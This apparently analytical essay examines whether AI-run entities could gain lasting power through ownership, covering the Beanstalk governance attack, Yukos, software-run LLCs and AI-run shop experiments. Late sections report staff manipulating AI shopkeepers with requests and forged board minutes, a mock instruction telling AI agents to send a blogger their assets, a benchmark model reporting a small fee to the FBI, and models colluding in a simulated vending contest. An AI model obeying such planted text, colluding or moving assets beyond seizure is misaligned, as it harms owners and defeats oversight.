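Beanstalk issued Beans, a stablecoin, which is a token meant to hold a steady value, here one dollar. People who deposited money in Beanstalk received votes. An emergency proposal could take effect one day after submission if two thirds of the votes supported it.

The attacker submitted a proposal to transfer Beanstalk's funds, waited a day, and then took out a flash loan, which the borrower must repay within the same transaction. If the borrower can't, the whole transaction fails and no loan is made, so the lender needs no collateral and doesn't have to know who the borrower is. According to Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability*, the attacker borrowed over a billion dollars. The security firm Halborn says the attacker deposited enough of it to control 79% of Beanstalk's votes.

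Estimates of Beanstalk's losses depend on what they include. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* puts the loss at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), the development team's account, counts only the $77 million of users' money that wasn't in Beanstalk's own tokens. Most of the difference between the two loss figures is probably Beans, which lost most of their value after the attack.

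Veridise points out that the contract did what its code specified. Someone might still have caught the flaw in advance. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that Beanstalk had paid for an audit, but the auditor later said the code in use differed from the code it had checked, which the developers disputed.

The one-day delay gave members little protection because it came before the vote. The proposal had hardly any support that day, so members could have recognized the danger only by studying what it would do. Once the attacker had the votes, the proposal passed and paid out immediately.

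Many DAOs avoid this problem by taking a snapshot, a record of how many tokens each member holds at a fixed moment before voting starts. *SoK*, a study of attacks on DAOs by Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024), describes this design and the timelock, a compulsory wait between a successful vote and its execution. A flash loan doesn't work against a snapshot because the borrower has already returned the tokens when the balances are recorded. A timelock doesn't stop the vote from passing, but members can see the result and may have time to cancel the payment or withdraw their money.

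Listed companies use something like a snapshot. In Delaware, the board can set a record date between 10 and 60 days before a shareholder meeting, and whoever owns shares on that date can vote. This prevents voting with shares borrowed for only a few seconds, but someone can still borrow shares for a few days and vote them. In 2002 the hedge fund Laxey Partners owned about 1% of the property company British Land and borrowed roughly another 8% before a shareholder vote. It lost, but it had no money at risk in most of the shares it voted. Buterin made the same complaint about tokens eight months before the Beanstalk attack. FXStreet (2021) quotes him as saying that the borrower has "governance power without economic interest", while the lender has economic interest without governance power.

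### Why the Beanstalk transfer stood

Beanstalk's developers paused the project and destroyed the Beans that the attacker had left behind. They offered the attacker 10% of the stolen money for returning the rest, and relaunched in August without it, according to *Beanstalk Farms Lost $182 Million Due To The Governance Mechanism* (2022). The developers controlled Beanstalk's contracts but not the attacker's wallet. The attacker exchanged the stolen funds for ether and sent it through Tornado Cash, a service that mixes many people's coins to hide where they came from.

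Ethereum's users could still have organised another fork. The comparison with The DAO suggests why they didn't.

| | The DAO | Beanstalk |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker got | 3.6 million ether, about $50 million | About $76 million |
| Size relative to all ether | About 4.5% | About 0.02% |
| Wait before the transfer | None | One day |
| Wait before the attacker could spend the money | At least 27 days | None |
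| Users with a direct interest in reversal | Investors with about 14% of all ether | Depositors in one small project |

Beanstalk's attacker could move the coins without waiting, which was probably enough to rule out recovering them through a software change. By the time users had written, debated and installed new software, the coins would have passed to other people, and recovering them would have meant taking them from people who had done nothing wrong. The loss was also tiny relative to Ethereum, which had grown so much that Beanstalk's depositors would have needed help from many users who had never heard of them.

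The concentration of mining explains less. A few mining pools still produced most of Ethereum's blocks in April 2022, so enough miners could have acted together. But a fork had become more disruptive. A fork copies every token on the blockchain, including stablecoins backed by dollars in a bank, but it can't copy the dollars, so the stablecoin's issuer has to choose which copy to honour. Before Ethereum stopped using miners in September 2022, for example, Circle announced that it would honour its stablecoin, USDC, only on the version without miners. Anyone planning a fork today would need support from companies like Circle.

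Users have also reversed thefts since The DAO. In May 2025 a thief took about $220 million from Cetus, a leading exchange on Sui, a younger blockchain. Sui had only about a hundred main operators, and they quickly began to refuse transactions from the thief's wallets, which froze around $160 million. About a week later, operators and token holders with roughly 90% of the voting power approved a plan to return the frozen money. The loss was large for Sui, and the operators were few enough to act before all the money had gone.

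A DAO's members can sometimes save its funds without help from the wider network. In November 2023 an attacker spent ten hours buying tokens in Indexed Finance, a nearly abandoned DAO, and proposed to take over its funds. Members narrowly voted this down. Six days later another attacker tried the same thing with enough tokens to outvote them. But members had already started voting on a proposal to lock the funds permanently, and the attacker had bought in too late to vote on it. Neither side wanted the funds locked, so they negotiated through messages attached to Ethereum transactions. The attacker withdrew in exchange for about $10,000, according to Feichtinger and colleagues, who attribute the outcome partly to luck.

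### What a token controls outside the blockchain

Nothing physical moved in any of these cases. Feichtinger and colleagues cite an estimate that DAOs held over $30 billion, less than 0.1% of the world's household wealth. An AI-run entity that captured all of it could afford many mines but would still have to buy them.

The rights a token gives its owner outside the blockchain depend on the law and on the contract behind it. In March 2026, American regulators sorted tokens into five categories and classed 16 tokens as digital commodities, as Wu describes. These categories mainly determine which rules issuers and traders must follow, and don't settle whether a token's owner also owns a share or a flat.

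Some tokens are shares. Delaware has let companies keep their list of shareholders on a blockchain since 2017, and in 2025 the financial firm Galaxy Digital made some of its shares available as tokens. When one approved wallet sends them to another, the official register changes and the buyer becomes a shareholder. Other tokens only follow a share's price. The xStocks tokens that the exchange Kraken began to offer in 2025 carry no votes. When the broker Robinhood gave European customers "OpenAI tokens" that year, OpenAI said publicly that they were not equity in the company, so someone who captured all of them would have gained no control rights over OpenAI.

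A property token usually represents an interest in a company that owns the building. RealT, an American firm, has sold fractions of hundreds of Detroit houses this way to investors around the world. In July 2025 the city sued RealT and its affiliates over more than 400 properties that it said were in poor condition. Investors could trade their tokens within minutes, but the houses still needed repairs, and a local court could decide what happened to them. Dubai went further in 2025 by starting a pilot that links tokens to its land registry, though a token there still depends on the registry's cooperation to become title.

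Loans can change hands more easily because the asset is itself a promise to pay. Most American states have adopted Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which lets a borrower agree to pay whoever controls a digital record. Someone who buys that record in good faith, without knowing of any other claim to it, can keep it even if the seller stole it. A thief who resells quickly may therefore put the loan beyond its former owner's reach, much as a quick sale of stolen coins makes it unfair to reverse the theft with a fork. But if the borrower defaults on a loan secured by her house, the new lender still has to go through foreclosure.

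### Who can freeze or reissue a token

Many tokens, like DTC's, have an issuer with special powers over them. Circle can block any wallet from sending or receiving USDC. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, can also destroy tokens in one wallet and create replacements in another. In November 2023 it froze about $225 million in private wallets linked to a fraud ring in Southeast Asia. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 American law that takes effect by January 2027, will require stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze, seize or destroy tokens when they receive a lawful order.

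A court can sometimes use powers that a project's developers kept for themselves. In February 2023 the High Court in London ordered Oasis, a company that ran a website for managing crypto loans, to help recover assets stolen a year earlier. The thief had deposited the assets in Oasis's contracts, presumably thinking they were safe there. A small group of key holders could change how the contracts worked, and they used that ability to take back well over $100 million.

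This matters for AI agents because, according to Wu, they mostly pay with stablecoins, particularly USDC. The sender may be unable to reverse an agent's payment, but Circle can still freeze the USDC in the recipient's wallet. To do so, it must identify the wallet and act before the owner swaps the tokens for something else, as the Beanstalk attacker did.

AI systems might prefer money that nobody can freeze. Wu describes an experiment in which the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which promotes bitcoin, had 36 language models make monetary decisions in 9,000 scenarios, using prompts that didn't suggest any currency. The models chose stablecoins for 53% of payments but bitcoin for 79% of long-term savings. Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze it, so to seize an agent's savings, a court would have to find the key or someone who could be made to hand it over. It would be easier to stop the agent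 from buying a copper mine with those savings, because the sale would need a willing seller and a government that recognised the new owner.

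## Russia's loans-for-shares auctions and the seizure of Yukos

A government that recognises a new owner can later withdraw that recognition. Between 1995 and 1997, a few Russian bankers gained control of several of the country's largest oil and metals companies through auctions that their own banks helped to run. In December 2004 the state auctioned the main production unit of one of those companies, Yukos, less than fourteen months after police arrested its chief executive.

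All the owners in this case were people, so it is only an analogy for AI-run entities. But we can use it to test whether legal ownership of an economy's main assets gives lasting power, because a small group acquired such assets quickly and one of its members then fell out with the state.

### Lending to the state against shares

In 1995 the Russian government badly needed money. It had budgeted for about $1.9 billion from selling state companies that year, but by September it had raised only about $36 million, partly because parliament had banned the sale of shares in oil companies. The banker Vladimir Potanin suggested getting around the ban by having banks lend the government money and hold shares in state companies as security. If the government hadn't repaid a loan by September 1996, the lender could sell the shares and keep 30% of any profit.

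According to Daniel Treisman's *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (2010), the government borrowed about $800 million against stakes in 12 companies and never repaid it, and the lenders then sold the stakes, usually to themselves. Bidders were supposed to compete by offering larger loans, but the winner was often a front for the auction's organiser. The oil company Surgutneftegaz held its auction in a remote Siberian town whose airport closed that day, and the company's own pension fund won.

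Potanin's bank organised the auction for Norilsk Nickel, one of the world's largest nickel producers, and won with a bid $100,000 above the minimum. A rival offered $355 million, more than twice as much, but the organisers disqualified it, saying its guarantor was too small. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank, Menatep, both ran and won the auction for Yukos. The amounts in the table come from Treisman.

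| | Yukos | Norilsk Nickel |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | 45% | 38% |
| Auction for the right to lend | 8 December 1995 | 17 November 1995 |
| Loan | $159 million | $170.1 million |
| Stock market value of the stake, October 1995 | $290.5 million | $263.6 million |
| Final sale of the shares | December 1996 | August 1997 |
| Total the state received | $159.8 million | $230.2 million |

The Norilsk stake carried just over half of the votes because a quarter of the company's shares were non-voting. Menatep won another 33% of Yukos on the day of the loan auction by promising to invest in the company.

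### From shares to cash and oil

Winning an auction didn't give the bankers control of the oil or the nickel. Khodorkovsky said Yukos came with $3 billion in debt, and its main production unit, Yuganskneftegaz, was selling its oil through a network of Chechen gangsters. Soviet-era managers still ran the plants and often had friends in the local police.

The new owners first had to gain control of the sales revenue. Russian oil groups commonly did this by buying oil from their own subsidiaries at low prices. Suppose outsiders own half of a subsidiary that pumps oil worth $15 a barrel. If the parent company makes it sell the oil to a trading company for $5, the other $10 goes to the trading company's owners, and the outsiders get none of it. The new owners also reduced minority shareholders' stakes by issuing new shares, and they replaced managers. Khodorkovsky hired 20 executives from foreign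 firms.

Production took longer to change. Russian oil output had roughly halved since the late 1980s, and Yukos pumped about 35 million tonnes a year in both 1996 and 1998. Yukos cut its spending on exploration and production from $467 million in 1998 to $92 million in 1999, after the oil price and the rouble collapsed. It spent over $1.1 billion in the first ten months of 2003, and that year it pumped about 81 million tonnes, nearly a fifth of Russia's oil. Part of the increase came from another oil company it had bought. Norilsk's nickel output rose less, from under 200,000 tonnes a year in the mid-1990s to about 240,000 in 2003.

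### The 1996 election

The government made the loan deals before the presidential election of June 1996 and left the sale of the shares until afterwards. Many people expected the Communist candidate, Gennady Zyuganov, to win and cancel the deals. The investor George Soros reportedly told an associate of Boris Berezovsky, who was bidding for the oil company Sibneft, "This package is worth nothing." The lenders therefore had a strong reason to help President Boris Yeltsin win re-election.

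Berezovsky effectively controlled Russia's most-watched television channel, and Vladimir Gusinsky owned its main private rival, NTV. Both channels supported Yeltsin, who won re-election. Potanin then served as deputy prime minister for about six months, and Berezovsky served as a senior official of the Security Council for about a year.

Yegor Gaidar, a former prime minister, thought Zyuganov would have had a much better chance of winning without the scheme. Treisman doubts that it made much difference, because the tycoons had plenty of other reasons to fear the Communists. Gusinsky won nothing in the auctions but still used NTV to support Yeltsin.

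Their influence also had limits. In 1997 the government sold a stake in the telephone company Svyazinvest in an honest auction, and Potanin's group outbid Gusinsky's. Gusinsky and Berezovsky used their media to attack the officials responsible. Several officials lost their jobs, but Potanin's group kept the stake.

### Was the scheme as bad as its reputation?

Critics have usually described the scheme as a giveaway to political friends. The Moscow Times' *Auctions Were Loans for Buddies* made that argument while the auctions were under way. The economist Joseph Stiglitz later wrote that the new owners had stripped the companies and left them close to bankruptcy. Another economist, Konstantin Sonin, wrote in Project Syndicate that the scheme exchanged the most valuable parts of Soviet industry for political support.

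Treisman agrees that the auctions looked corrupt, but he disputes almost every other criticism of them. The pledged stakes were worth 8% to 10% of a very small stock market. The state sold its Yukos shares at 45% below market value and its Norilsk shares at 13% below, compared with an average discount of about 34% in share sales by governments in ten other emerging markets. By far the largest discounts went to Soviet-era managers who bought shares in companies they already ran. Output at the three oil companies that went to outside tycoons rose 62% between 1999 and 2003, compared with 15% at three state-owned ones.

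Treisman's argument is strongest on output, which is hard to fake. Profits are less reliable evidence, because owners who had been moving them out of a company could raise reported profits by stopping. He compares the sale prices with the market value of ordinary shares, but Norilsk's buyer was also getting control of the company. The rejected bid of $355 million was about 35% above the market value of the stake, although he doubts that every losing bidder had the money.

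The price was low partly because buyers doubted they would be able to keep the shares. A buyer who saw an even chance of losing the shares without compensation would pay at most half of what they would otherwise be worth. The tycoons made much of their money when their ownership survived the next election, which was far from certain when they bought.

How much they controlled also limits the analogy. Berezovsky claimed in 1996 that seven bankers controlled half of the economy. Treisman calculates that their main industrial companies had revenues equal to about 6% of national output, and he thinks a fuller count could hardly exceed 15%. Guriev and Rachinsky's *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* describes a small number of tycoons as controlling a substantial share of the economy by the early 2000s. But these owners never held nearly everything, and the state could still pay its police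 from other revenue.

### How the state took Yukos back

Vladimir Putin became president in 2000 and supposedly offered to let the tycoons keep their companies if they stayed out of politics. William Tompson (2004) admits that he was among those who wrongly expected this arrangement to last. He argues that Putin found it harder than the tycoons did to make his promises believable, and increasingly so as he gained power. Owners have no way to hold a strong president to a promise not to seize their companies.

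Khodorkovsky was Russia's richest man. He funded opposition parties and was discussing the sale of a large stake in Yukos to an American oil company. Police arrested him on 25 October 2003, and he stayed in prison until December 2013. Arbitrators later found that his trial lacked due process, according to International Arbitration.

The arrest removed him from the business, but the state used tax law to take the company's assets. The dates below come from the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *OAO Neftyanaya Kompaniya Yukos v. Russia* (2011). In December 2003 the tax ministry reported that Yukos had avoided tax in 2000 by selling oil through 22 trading companies in low-tax regions, most of them shams. On 14 April 2004 the ministry demanded about €2.9 billion. Yukos received the demand the next day and had until 16 April to pay. By then a court had barred it from selling some of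 its assets, which made it harder to raise the money.

The government claimed that Yukos also hid its shareholder register, which bailiffs needed to enforce the court's order. A few hours before the bailiffs arrived, Yukos had allegedly dismissed the firm that kept the register. The register then went by ordinary post to another part of Russia, and nobody could find it for weeks.

This didn't save the company. On 14 July the bailiffs seized its shares in Yuganskneftegaz, which produced more than half of its oil. Tax claims for later years followed, and by 17 December Yukos owed over $12 billion. Two days later the state auctioned 76.79% of Yuganskneftegaz. The only bidder, an almost unknown company called Baikalfinansgrup, won at $9.4 billion. By the end of the month, the state oil company Rosneft had bought Baikalfinansgrup.

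Yukos had tried to stop the sale by filing for bankruptcy in Texas. A judge there barred a subsidiary of Gazprom, the state gas company, from bidding and barred Western banks from financing it. The subsidiary attended the auction but made no bid. The judge's order may have changed who bought the shares, but Yukos lost them anyway. The Texas court dismissed the bankruptcy case in February 2005, noting that most of Yukos's assets were oil and gas in Russia, where the court could do very little without the government's cooperation.

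A bank hired by the bailiffs valued Yuganskneftegaz at $15.7 billion to $18.3 billion. The winner paid 22% to 33% less than the auctioned stake's share of that value, though the valuation left out tax claims against Yuganskneftegaz itself. The Moscow Times' *British Court Allows Yukos Shareholders to Pursue Russian Assets in $65Bln Dispute* (2026) puts the discount at more than 60%, which would imply a much higher value. The proceeds went towards Yukos's tax debt, not to its shareholders.

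Oil production changed much less than ownership did. Workers kept the wells running, and Yuganskneftegaz pumped about as much in 2005 as in 2004. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006, and its trustee sold its remaining Russian assets the next year. IISD's *Yukos v. Russia* (2014) records that Rosneft and Gazprom acquired them and that Yukos was off the company register by November 2007.

### Tax enforcement or expropriation?

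Two international bodies judged the case differently. The European Court of Human Rights did not accept that Russia had used the tax cases as a pretext to destroy Yukos, but it found violations of the company's rights, including its right to a fair trial (*European Court finds Russia did not misuse legal proceedings to destroy YUKOS*, 2011). It also found that the decision to auction Yuganskneftegaz removed the company's "only hope of survival", according to Monckton Chambers' *Yukos v. Russia* (2014). The court later awarded about €1.9 billion.

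In July 2014, three arbitrators held unanimously that Russia's measures amounted to expropriation, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Final Awards Issued in 3 Arbitrations Between Former Shareholders of Yukos* (2014). They awarded the shareholders about $50 billion, a sum they had reduced because the shareholders were partly at fault.

The evidence partly supports both findings. Yukos used sham companies, and the state collected the company's taxes in a way that it was very unlikely to survive. Other tycoons had used similar tax arrangements and kept their companies. A government may therefore be able to remove an owner without a new law by enforcing an existing one much more harshly than usual, especially if the owner has already broken it.

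### A claim for $65 billion

The three shareholder companies that won the arbitration had owned over 70% of Yukos, according to Mondaq's *Historic Award in the Yukos Majority Shareholders Arbitration*. They lost their control rights but kept a very large financial claim. Because the arbitration had its legal seat in the Netherlands, Russia asked Dutch courts to cancel the awards. A district court did so in 2016, an appeal court restored them in 2020, and the Supreme Court referred one issue to another court in 2021. On 17 October 2025 the Supreme Court rejected Russia's last appeal. By then Russia owed more than $65 billion with interest, according to OSW's *Final verdict in the ‘Yukos case’* (2025).

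In March 2026 London's High Court allowed the shareholders to pursue Russian assets in Britain. Russia had argued that Yukos's original owners obtained their shares through bribery in the 1990s. The judge ruled that this would be no defence even if Russia could prove it, because such a case is "not a moral beauty contest" (Mondaq, *Latest Development In The USD 50 Billion Yukos Saga*). Russia has appealed. In October the Court of Appeal ordered it to put up nearly £1 million as security because it saw a real risk that Russia would refuse to pay if it lost (Simson 2026, *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*).

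A federal court in Washington paused the American case in November 2026 while an appeals court considers another case that raises the same issue, according to *DC Judge Pauses Decade-Old $50B Yukos-Russia Award Suit* (Dreid, 2026).

The shareholders had collected about $1.9 million by March 2026, mostly from the sale of vodka trademarks, according to The Moscow Times. That is about three cents for every $1,000 they are owed. Foreign courts can confirm that a state owes money, but they can enforce the debt only against assets in their jurisdiction, and many state assets, such as embassies, are immune.

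### What the owners had needed from the state

The tycoons depended on the state from the beginning. Officials let the banks run the auctions, registrars recorded the new shareholders, and courts and police could help the new owners against the old managers. Sonin argues that Russian businessmen had to be powerful and politically connected or nobody would honour contracts with them. Khodorkovsky gained money and influence from owning Yukos, but he still did not control the bailiffs.

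Potanin's experience supports this reading. He obtained Norilsk Nickel through the same scheme, in an auction that was no fairer and in which a rival was disqualified. But he stayed on good terms with the Kremlin, the state chose to enforce his title, and he still held over a third of the company decades later, in 2025.

The seizure did little to return power to ordinary Russians, however, because control passed from a group of shareholders to officials and state companies. A government that took back assets from AI-run entities might likewise keep the power for itself, so taking them back would protect people from disempowerment only if they had some control over the government.

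### How AI-run entities would differ

Most of Yukos's oil was in Russia, so the Russian state could take it. But in 2005 Yukos's managers put its foreign businesses under Dutch foundations, beyond the reach of Russia's bankruptcy trustee. The next year, a Dutch subsidiary sold its stake in a Lithuanian refinery for about $1.5 billion. An AI-run entity with assets in forty countries could lose everything in one of them and keep operating. Governments would have to act together to seize all its assets, and some would be tempted to offer it a safe home. But mines and data centres can't move, so each government could still seize the ones on its own territory.

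Police could not imprison an AI system, and threats of fines or dissolution might not affect it as they would a human owner. This may matter less for seizing assets than it seems, because a court and bailiffs, not Khodorkovsky's arrest, transferred Yuganskneftegaz. The arrest probably had more effect on other tycoons, who could see what might happen to them. An AI system might not care what happened to a rival system, but the people who worked for it would still have something to fear.

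Yukos had eight months between the first large tax demand and the auction, and it spent much of that time fighting in court and offering other shares as payment. An AI-run entity could use a similar period to move its money, perhaps into bitcoin, sell what it could, and lobby in every country where it operated.

Few Russians wanted to defend the tycoons. In a survey that Treisman cites, only 18.5% thought privatised companies should stay with their current owners without any change. By contrast, the DAO in Critch's story gives away houses, so politicians who tried to seize its property would risk angering millions of voters who lived in those houses or hoped to get one.

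**Dependence on the owner's services.** The Russian state could remove Yukos's owners without shutting down the wells because the engineers and drillers kept working after Rosneft took over. If AI systems both owned an oil company and did its work, seizing the shares would give the state legal control of the wells but nobody to operate them. The state would have to make the AI systems keep working, replace them with other systems, or find enough people who still knew how to run an oilfield. It would be weaker still if its tax office, courts and police also relied on the systems that owned the company, because it would need their help to carry out the seizure.

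## AI agents that run businesses under present law

Under American law, only legal persons can own things, which means human beings, companies and a few other bodies such as trusts. An AI system isn't a legal person, so it can't own even one share in an oil company. But it can decide what a company buys, sells and signs, and the company owns whatever it buys. So AI-run entities like those in Critch's story can exist without any new law if someone sets up a company for the software and the software is good enough to run it.

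### Who is bound when software signs

No federal or state law recognises an AI system as an independent legal actor, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq, so courts attribute whatever an AI agent does to a person or company. If an agent signs a lease for a company that owns flats, the company is the landlord and owes the tenant repairs. If the agent pays a fraudster, the company loses the money, and its owners can't sue the agent.

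A company is usually bound by a contract its software makes, even if no human read it. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law under which two programs can form a contract even if nobody reviews the terms. After a customer relied on wrong advice from Air Canada's chatbot, the airline tried to avoid responsibility by suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800.

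Broad instructions make attribution harder. In one of Mondaq's examples, an agent told to cut transaction costs might send payments through a middleman who gets the user into trouble with regulators. An employer can sometimes argue that a human agent exceeded her authority, but someone who told a program to "reduce expenses" has set few limits for it to exceed, so a court will probably hold him to the result. This is hard on careless users, but it makes AI-run businesses easier to trade with, because a supplier can normally enforce an order placed by a program.

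Fagan (2026) points out in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that in Delaware and other states, the directors of a corporation must be human beings, though the board can follow an AI system's advice on every question. A limited liability company (LLC) doesn't need a board. Its owners, called members, can arrange its management almost however they like in a private contract called the operating agreement. Lawyers who want to put software in charge therefore start with the LLC.

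### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, began with money. Banks open accounts only for people and organisations, but anyone or anything with the right key can spend bitcoin. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, imagined that software managing a network of vending machines could build up a fortune of its own this way. To buy a house or sign an enforceable contract, it would also need a legal form. The method in Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, has four steps:

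1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She has it adopt an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a particular program decides.
3. She transfers the program and its computers to the LLC.
4. She resigns, and nobody replaces her.

The LLC now owns the software that directs it, and nobody inside the company can overrule that software. A state can still regulate or dissolve the LLC, and a customer can still sue it. If the software didn't know how to hire a lawyer, the LLC would lose every lawsuit by default, so Bayern suggests that the founder put one on retainer before she leaves.

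Lawyers mostly disagree about the last step. Under a uniform act that many states have copied, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues that the founder can change this period in the operating agreement, because the act lists the dissolution rules that an agreement can't alter and this one isn't on the list. Even a dissolved LLC still exists while someone settles its affairs, which can take years. Fagan reads the list the same way but is still unsure whether an LLC without members could lawfully outlast the 90 days.

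Matthew Scherer made the main case against the method in a series of blog posts and then in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). According to Bayern, Scherer relies partly on statutory definitions such as New York's, which defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that the definition does not apply where the context requires otherwise, and that another section of the same statute lets an LLC survive for a time without members. Virginia lets people form an LLC before it has any members. Lawyers register such "shelf" companies in advance and keep them until a client needs one.

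Scherer also argues that courts would find the arrangement absurd. He has a point, since legislators who allowed an empty company to sit unused presumably weren't thinking of one that buys houses. Bayern answers with an example in which a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out and sue. The seller has her money and the neighbours have lost nothing, so it is hard to see whom a court would help by dissolving the company, or who should then get the house.

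A cautious founder could also avoid the disputed step by setting up two LLCs, making each a member of the other, and resigning from both. She could instead keep human members who have no practical power. Bayern imagines 1,000 strangers who each accept a small payment to join, under an agreement that requires 990 of them to approve any change to it. If the founder pays 20 of them to vote no every time, at most 980 can agree, which is too few to change it.

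Only one American state would have to allow a memberless LLC run by software, because the other states apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs. Bayern, Burri and colleagues have looked at variants under German, Swiss and British law, and Reyes (2021) describes American states that have changed their company law for businesses run by code. But no American court seems to have ruled on a memberless LLC run by software, so Bayern's claim remains a prediction about how judges would read the statutes.

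### LoPucki's warning

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, largely agreed with Bayern about the law and was alarmed by it. In a newspaper article, *Algorithmic entities* (2018), he claimed that legal scholars generally agree that anyone can legally put an algorithm in control of a company. In a law review article of the same name, he suggested that human survival may depend on rejecting Bayern's premises. He expected algorithms to use companies to conceal themselves while accumulating wealth and causing harm.

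*Algorithmic Entities*, the longer article, gives several reasons why governments would struggle to stop this. One is that they can't tell who controls the companies they register, particularly in the United States. This is still largely true. In 2021 Congress required most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States.

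LoPucki also argued that no government could regulate algorithmic control, because states and countries compete for company registrations and a company can easily re-register in a more permissive one. This argument is less convincing for companies that own physical things. A landlord company can re-register elsewhere in a day, but its flats stay where they are, and the government there can decide who may own them. More than twenty American states already restrict foreign ownership of farmland, wherever the buyer's company is registered. A similar rule for AI-run buyers would work only if officials could find out who was making a company's decisions, so LoPucki's first problem would remain.

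### Manfred and Aineko LLC

In May 2026 a start-up called ClawBank claimed that its AI agent, Manfred, had registered a company, Aineko LLC, in Ohio. Manfred and Aineko are also the names of an entrepreneur and his robot cat in Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005), in which automated companies eventually push people out of the inner solar system.

According to BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), the agent then applied for an employer identification number, which American businesses need for tax, and received it within seconds. It also opened an insured bank account in the LLC's name and set up a wallet for more than 30 digital assets. It couldn't yet trade by itself, but ClawBank's developer, Conder, said in an interview quoted by Fanatical Futurist (2026) that this feature might arrive by the end of the month.

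The published accounts disagree about how much people were involved. BlockEden.xyz says no human signed anything. The blog Rentier Digital claims that Conder signed as the LLC's legal guarantor, which would make him liable for a broken contract or an injury. Nobody seems to have published a document that settles the question, but the official forms make it likely that at least one person was named.

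Ohio requires a new LLC to name a statutory agent, a person or company in the state who agrees to accept legal papers for it. The tax authority requires a private company to name a "responsible party", a human with a taxpayer number. A bank must normally identify at least one human who controls a new business customer, and anyone who owns a quarter or more of it. Manfred could have filled in all these forms, but it would have needed somebody to name on them.

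As LoPucki would have expected, the state filing wouldn't reveal who owns Aineko, because Ohio doesn't require an LLC to list its members. Ohio also doesn't require the operating agreement, which would normally settle who can replace Manfred or spend the money. The public record would show who receives the company's legal papers. The person on the bank's records could probably close the account. Whoever has the key controls the wallet, and a developer who built the wallet software may well have kept a copy of the key.

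Manfred's achievement was mostly paperwork, and people who apply for a tax number on the same website also get it at once. An agent could in principle repeat the process thousands of times, but the tax authority issues each responsible party only one number a day. To set up a thousand companies in five days, an agent would need two hundred willing people or stolen identities. The registration also doesn't test Bayern's theory, which is about what happens to a company after its last member leaves.

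Other companies sell similar services to ordinary customers. In *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*, Arvanaghi (2026) announced that customers of the financial firm Meow could have an AI agent form an LLC and open its bank account in one conversation. Each agent can run its own LLC, with its own account and card. The crypto exchange Coinbase released a tool that gives any agent a wallet. In *Coinbase must be concerned I'm at risk of running out of material*, White responded with a mock instruction for any AI agent reading her blog to send her all its assets.

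### From an office fridge to a shop with staff

White was joking, but people have persuaded AI shopkeepers to give up their stock in much the same way. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in business, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. Andon's staff restocked the fridge. The shop started with $1,000 and ended with less than $800. Claude gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them.

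Later that year, newer models with better tools mostly stopped losing money there, though their judgment remained naive. For example, one employee proposed a contract to buy onions at a fixed price in the future. The agents supported the idea until someone pointed out that the United States had banned onion futures in 1958.

A similar machine in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal* did much worse. Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) recalls that staff quickly manipulated it. They persuaded it to give its stock away, including a games console. When a second AI agent, acting as chief executive, tried to restore order, a reporter forged board minutes suspending its authority, and the agents accepted them. This took only a convincing PDF, not a billion-dollar loan like the one Beanstalk's attacker needed to capture control through that project's own rules.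 The minutes had no legal force, but by then the staff had the goods. The machine had started with $1,000 and ended more than $1,000 in debt.

These results are old for such a fast-moving technology, and the projects have since grown. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, with an agent called Luna in charge. Luna chooses the products and sets the prices, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). The shop's stock included word games and books about AI. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (June 2026) describes a business that expanded from one vending machine to AI-run stores and cafés within a year.

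Luna also advertised jobs, read applications, interviewed candidates by phone and chose two full-time workers, according to Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (2026). But Andon Labs formally employs them, and would still owe them their wages if Luna spent the whole budget. If Andon Labs switched Luna off, the two workers could probably keep the shop open, much as Yukos's engineers kept the wells running after the state removed the owners.

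### A simulated year of vending

Simulations make it easier to compare models, because each one gets the same business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a benchmark in which a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and deals with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. It starts with $500, and its score is its average final balance over five runs. In the first version of the benchmark, early in 2025, the best model averaged about $2,200. Its runs sometimes went badly wrong, and in one it tried to report a $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

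Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes the newest published test, in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on a busy San Francisco street for a simulated year. The models could email each other under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average balance of $11,182.

If the model also began with $500, its money grew more than twentyfold in a year, a continuously compounded rate of about 3.1. That is faster than in the most extreme case of the earlier calculation, where AI-run entities went from 0.1% of all wealth to half in three and a half years. But one vending machine can sell only a limited number of drinks. To keep growing at that rate, the model would have needed about twenty machines the next year and more than four hundred the year after, each with a site and someone to fill it. Andon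 Labs estimated in 2025 that a good player could make about $63,000 in a year without competitors, so even the single machine could probably have earned more.

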